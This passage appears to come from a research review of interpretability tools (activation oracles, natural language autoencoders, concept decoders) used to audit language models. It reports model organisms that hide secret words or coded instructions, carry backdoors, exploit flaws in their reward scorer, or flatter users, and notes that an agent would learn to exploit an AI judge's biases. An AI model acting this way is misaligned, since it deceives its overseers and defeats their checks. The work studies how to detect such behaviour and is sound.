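Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on four auditing tasks, using models that had acquired a secret or a harmful tendency through further training. The oracles had been trained only on the original models, before that further training. In the Taboo task, a model gives clues to a secret word without saying it. The oracle found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examined the model's internals. In a task with secret coded instructions, the same comparison was 59% to 52%, but methods that simply prompted the model did better than both. The oracle was the best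 or joint best method on the other three tasks, including one that required identifying the kind of bad advice a model had learned to give.

### Predicting the results of interventions

Both systems learn mostly from text and behaviour. Li and colleagues, who also trained their explainers on feature labels, tested the more mechanistic task that Steinhardt suggests. They used activation patching to replace some of a target model's activations on a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" with its activations on "Rome is the capital of". The explainer received the original sentence, the inserted activation and its location, and had to predict whether the answer would change and what the model would output.

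A trained copy of Qwen3 8B predicted both parts correctly for 64.0% of interventions on Qwen, up from 5.0% before training. Llama 3.1 8B did so for 54.1% of the same interventions. For interventions on Llama, Llama was correct 48.6% of the time and Qwen 41.7%.

These scores are weaker evidence of the explainers' understanding of activations than they seem. When Li and colleagues trained the Qwen explainer without the inserted activation, it still scored 59.9%, so it could learn most of the task from the sentence, the location of the change and regularities in the data. Including the activation raised the score by only about four percentage points, and the effect was similar for Llama.

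The team also trained models to predict what would happen if a hint were removed from a multiple-choice question. Qwen's score for predicting its own behaviour rose from 30.2% to 62.7%, but Llama's fell from 21.0% to 18.2%, so an unlimited supply of exact answers does not guarantee that a model can learn the task.

### Rebuilding activations from words

Activations themselves can also supply training examples without a catalogue. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. A description earned a higher reward when the reconstruction was more accurate.

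Both models started as copies of the target and were first trained on summaries that Claude wrote of ordinary text. Some early runs that skipped this step produced garbled text that still allowed a good reconstruction of the activations. In runs that included it, the descriptions stayed readable and eventually captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

The descriptions have helped in investigations. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that it was fixated on the user being a non-native English speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

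The descriptions are much less reliable on details. For a passage about Korean historical records, a description might name a source that the passage doesn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust general themes more than specific claims, especially when the same theme appears at several tokens. Rewarding reconstruction left the rate of false claims roughly flat throughout training.

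### Better oracles

Activation Oracles commonly invent details and give answers too vague to be wrong. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce both problems with four changes.

The most useful change was a new set of questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the target model's written reasoning in two and wrote questions about the second part, which the oracle had to answer using activations from the first. Claude tried to choose questions that the oracle might be able to answer from those activations but not from the words alone. The team also used text that the target had written, supplied activations from five neighbouring layers, and made the inserted activations stronger.

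Together, these changes raised the oracle's score on the team's new benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The new questions accounted for 0.066 of the increase. The team calls the gain in capability marginal but says the oracle is considerably easier to use. The oracle still often invents details. When trained for narrow tasks, it matched linear probes (simple detectors trained to find one property) but never clearly beat them.

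Asking the same question several times helps to identify unreliable answers. On the Taboo task, an oracle was right 46.6% of the time. Accuracy rose to 94.3% in cases where at least eight of ten attempts agreed, but these were only 19.4% of all cases.

Researchers still use the original recipe. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (November 2026) uses it to ask whether a model believes it is being evaluated or in normal use. The study presents the two options in both orders because an oracle may favour whichever comes last.

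### Rewarding useful methods

A more ambitious proposal is to reward an AI agent for inventing interpretability methods. The agent would develop a method on one set of tasks. A second agent would then attempt different tasks with and without the method, and the reward would depend on how much accuracy it added and how much computation it saved. For example, the second agent might have to estimate how much a model's test score could rise with better prompts. If the method cut the computation from 100 units to 40 with no loss of accuracy, the first agent would be rewarded for the 60 units saved.

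This approach would not require anyone to decide in advance whether good explanations consist of features, circuits or something else. But the tasks must take a lot of compute to solve by running the model and little to check. An AI judge can't supply the reward, because the agent would learn to exploit the judge's biases. That rules out direct training on some of the most important safety questions, such as in which situations a model would behave badly. There appear to be no published results from such a system yet.

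### Can it predict without describing the mechanism?

An interpreter could predict a model's behaviour well without showing how the model produces it. Anthropic describes Activation Oracles as fundamentally non-mechanistic. It also warns that an oracle, like other flexible mappings, may infer something that the target model never did, for example by combining separate clues to conclude that a user is Irish.

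One control is to edit the interpreter's description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. When Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description of its activation mentioned a plan to rhyme that with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes elsewhere in the description. They turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to Claude's activation. The rhyme changed about half the time.

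A second experiment was more convincing because the edit did not mention the new answer. Claude had instructions to give an odd number but could see that even numbers would earn a reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made Claude much more likely to give an odd number. Both experiments show that the descriptions contain information the model uses, but neither shows how the model gets from that information to its output.

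With Predictive Concept Decoders, researchers can instead check which concepts led to an answer. When Llama refused harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. A concept whose label mentions legal contexts was among the most active in 48 of 50 cases. This is limited support for the decoder's answer, because the label also mentions full stops and the concept may be active on many harmless prompts.

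The evidence is better in the case of Llama's error of ranking 9.11 above 9.9. About 30% of the decoder's responses mentioned dates and times, and concepts related to dates were active in over 90% of cases. Earlier researchers had found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrected the error.

### Does it really read the activations?

An interpreter is itself a language model, so it may recover the input text from the activations and then answer from its own knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) compared LatentQA with the same language model given only the text. On questions such as which currency a country uses, both averaged 0.64 out of 1 for Llama. For Ministral, the text-only model scored higher, at 0.68 against 0.61. In a further test, the interpreter had information that the target lacked, and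 it often used that information in its answers.

PersonaQA avoids this problem by using invented people. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about 100 of them, then gave the oracle activations from a sentence containing only a person's name. The oracle could not get someone's favourite food from the text or from its own knowledge. The oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for models without oracle training, so they had learned to read some information from the activations, but not much.

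*Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) has the most demanding controls. The researchers gave Qwen3 32B puzzles that were either complete or missing a key fact, and had it process exactly the same words partway through its reasoning on each, while its internal state differed. In 53 of 54 cases, the oracle gave the same verdict on whether information was missing. When the researchers asked about topics censored in China, the oracle's answers were as good or better without any activations.

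They also edited a model's earlier reasoning so that the model would reconsider for a different reason, but kept the words at the tested position the same. The oracle updated its answer correctly in 8 of 15 cases, but each time it only repeated a keyword from just before that position.

Bauer and colleagues argue that some of these tests underestimate oracles. On a test of whether a model was just telling the user what they wanted to hear, the original oracle was right only 50% of the time because it usually answered "No". But it tended to give "Yes" a higher probability when "Yes" was correct, and scored 0.83 on a measure where 0.5 is chance. This does not fully answer the criticism, because Jakkli and colleagues used the same kind of measure and got no higher than 0.60 on their version of the test. Bauer and colleagues' improved oracle also did considerably better than the original on a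 test with identical words in different contexts.

### Can it find behaviour that rarely occurs?

An interpreter that reads activations may not detect a backdoor until something triggers it. Training the interpreter on ordinary text doesn't solve this, because that text contains few examples of the backdoor behaviour.

Models with deliberately hidden behaviour are a useful test but may be too easy, because fine-tuning for one narrow purpose can leave a constant trace in the activations, even on unrelated prompts. Jakkli and colleagues found that oracles are very good at detecting faint traces of this kind. To weaken the traces in two of the tasks, Karvonen and colleagues used models whose fine-tuning data was 90% ordinary chat.

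Training the oracle on the suspect model can make the oracle worse at finding what that model hides. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, fine-tuned models to hide particular words, then trained oracles on those models. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model found the hidden word 94% of the time, oracles trained on models hiding other words found it 71% of the time, and an oracle trained on a model hiding the same word found it only 35% of the time. The word was still detectable inside that last oracle, which had apparently learned not to report it, probably because the word was present in every training example and so never helped the oracle tell one answer from another.

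Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had more success with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. They trained their describer only on general text, with no documents about these flaws, but an agent using its descriptions could still identify the cause of the model's odd behaviour without searching the training data. An SAE trained on general text did not reliably help.

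In a typical successful run, however, the agent first got the suspect model to show one of its habits, such as adding chocolate to a recipe. The describer also started as a copy of that model. The result is good evidence that an interpreter can explain rare behaviour once a prompt has triggered it, but not that it can find a trigger nobody has thought to try. Reading weights instead of activations could avoid the need for a trigger, but so far this has worked mainly on very small networks.

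### What a catalogue can still add

The case for starting training from a catalogue is weak. An ordinary SAE worked poorly as the encoder for the Predictive Concept Decoder, and feature descriptions added little to the training of Activation Oracles. Training the oracles to predict nearby text helped more and needed no labels. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that practice at describing activations helped in training an oracle, but predicting text often helped about as much and took less computation.

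A catalogue is more useful as a vocabulary. A feature dictionary can, in principle, show people something they were not looking for, whereas an oracle answers only the questions they think to ask. Huang and colleagues ended up making a new catalogue, with a written description for each of their 32,768 concepts. Their catalogue came out of training the interpreter, whereas in the argument from the PDB the catalogue comes first.

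Catalogues can also help check an interpreter's answers. In one test, a rigged tool returned 492 as the answer to a sum, but Claude Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491. The interpreter's descriptions of Claude's activations suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before using the tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then traced the calculation through SAE features and found features for "ends with 91" active before the tool returned its result. The SAE was trained separately from the interpreter, so their agreement is useful evidence that the descriptions were right.

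Labelled circuits could be even more valuable for testing than for training, because they describe intermediate steps that an interpreter might skip when it predicts an output. A test set can be much smaller than a training set, but its answers have to be more reliable. A few dozen well-established circuits, kept out of all training data, could be used to test whether an interpreter that predicts a network's behaviour can also identify how the network produces it.
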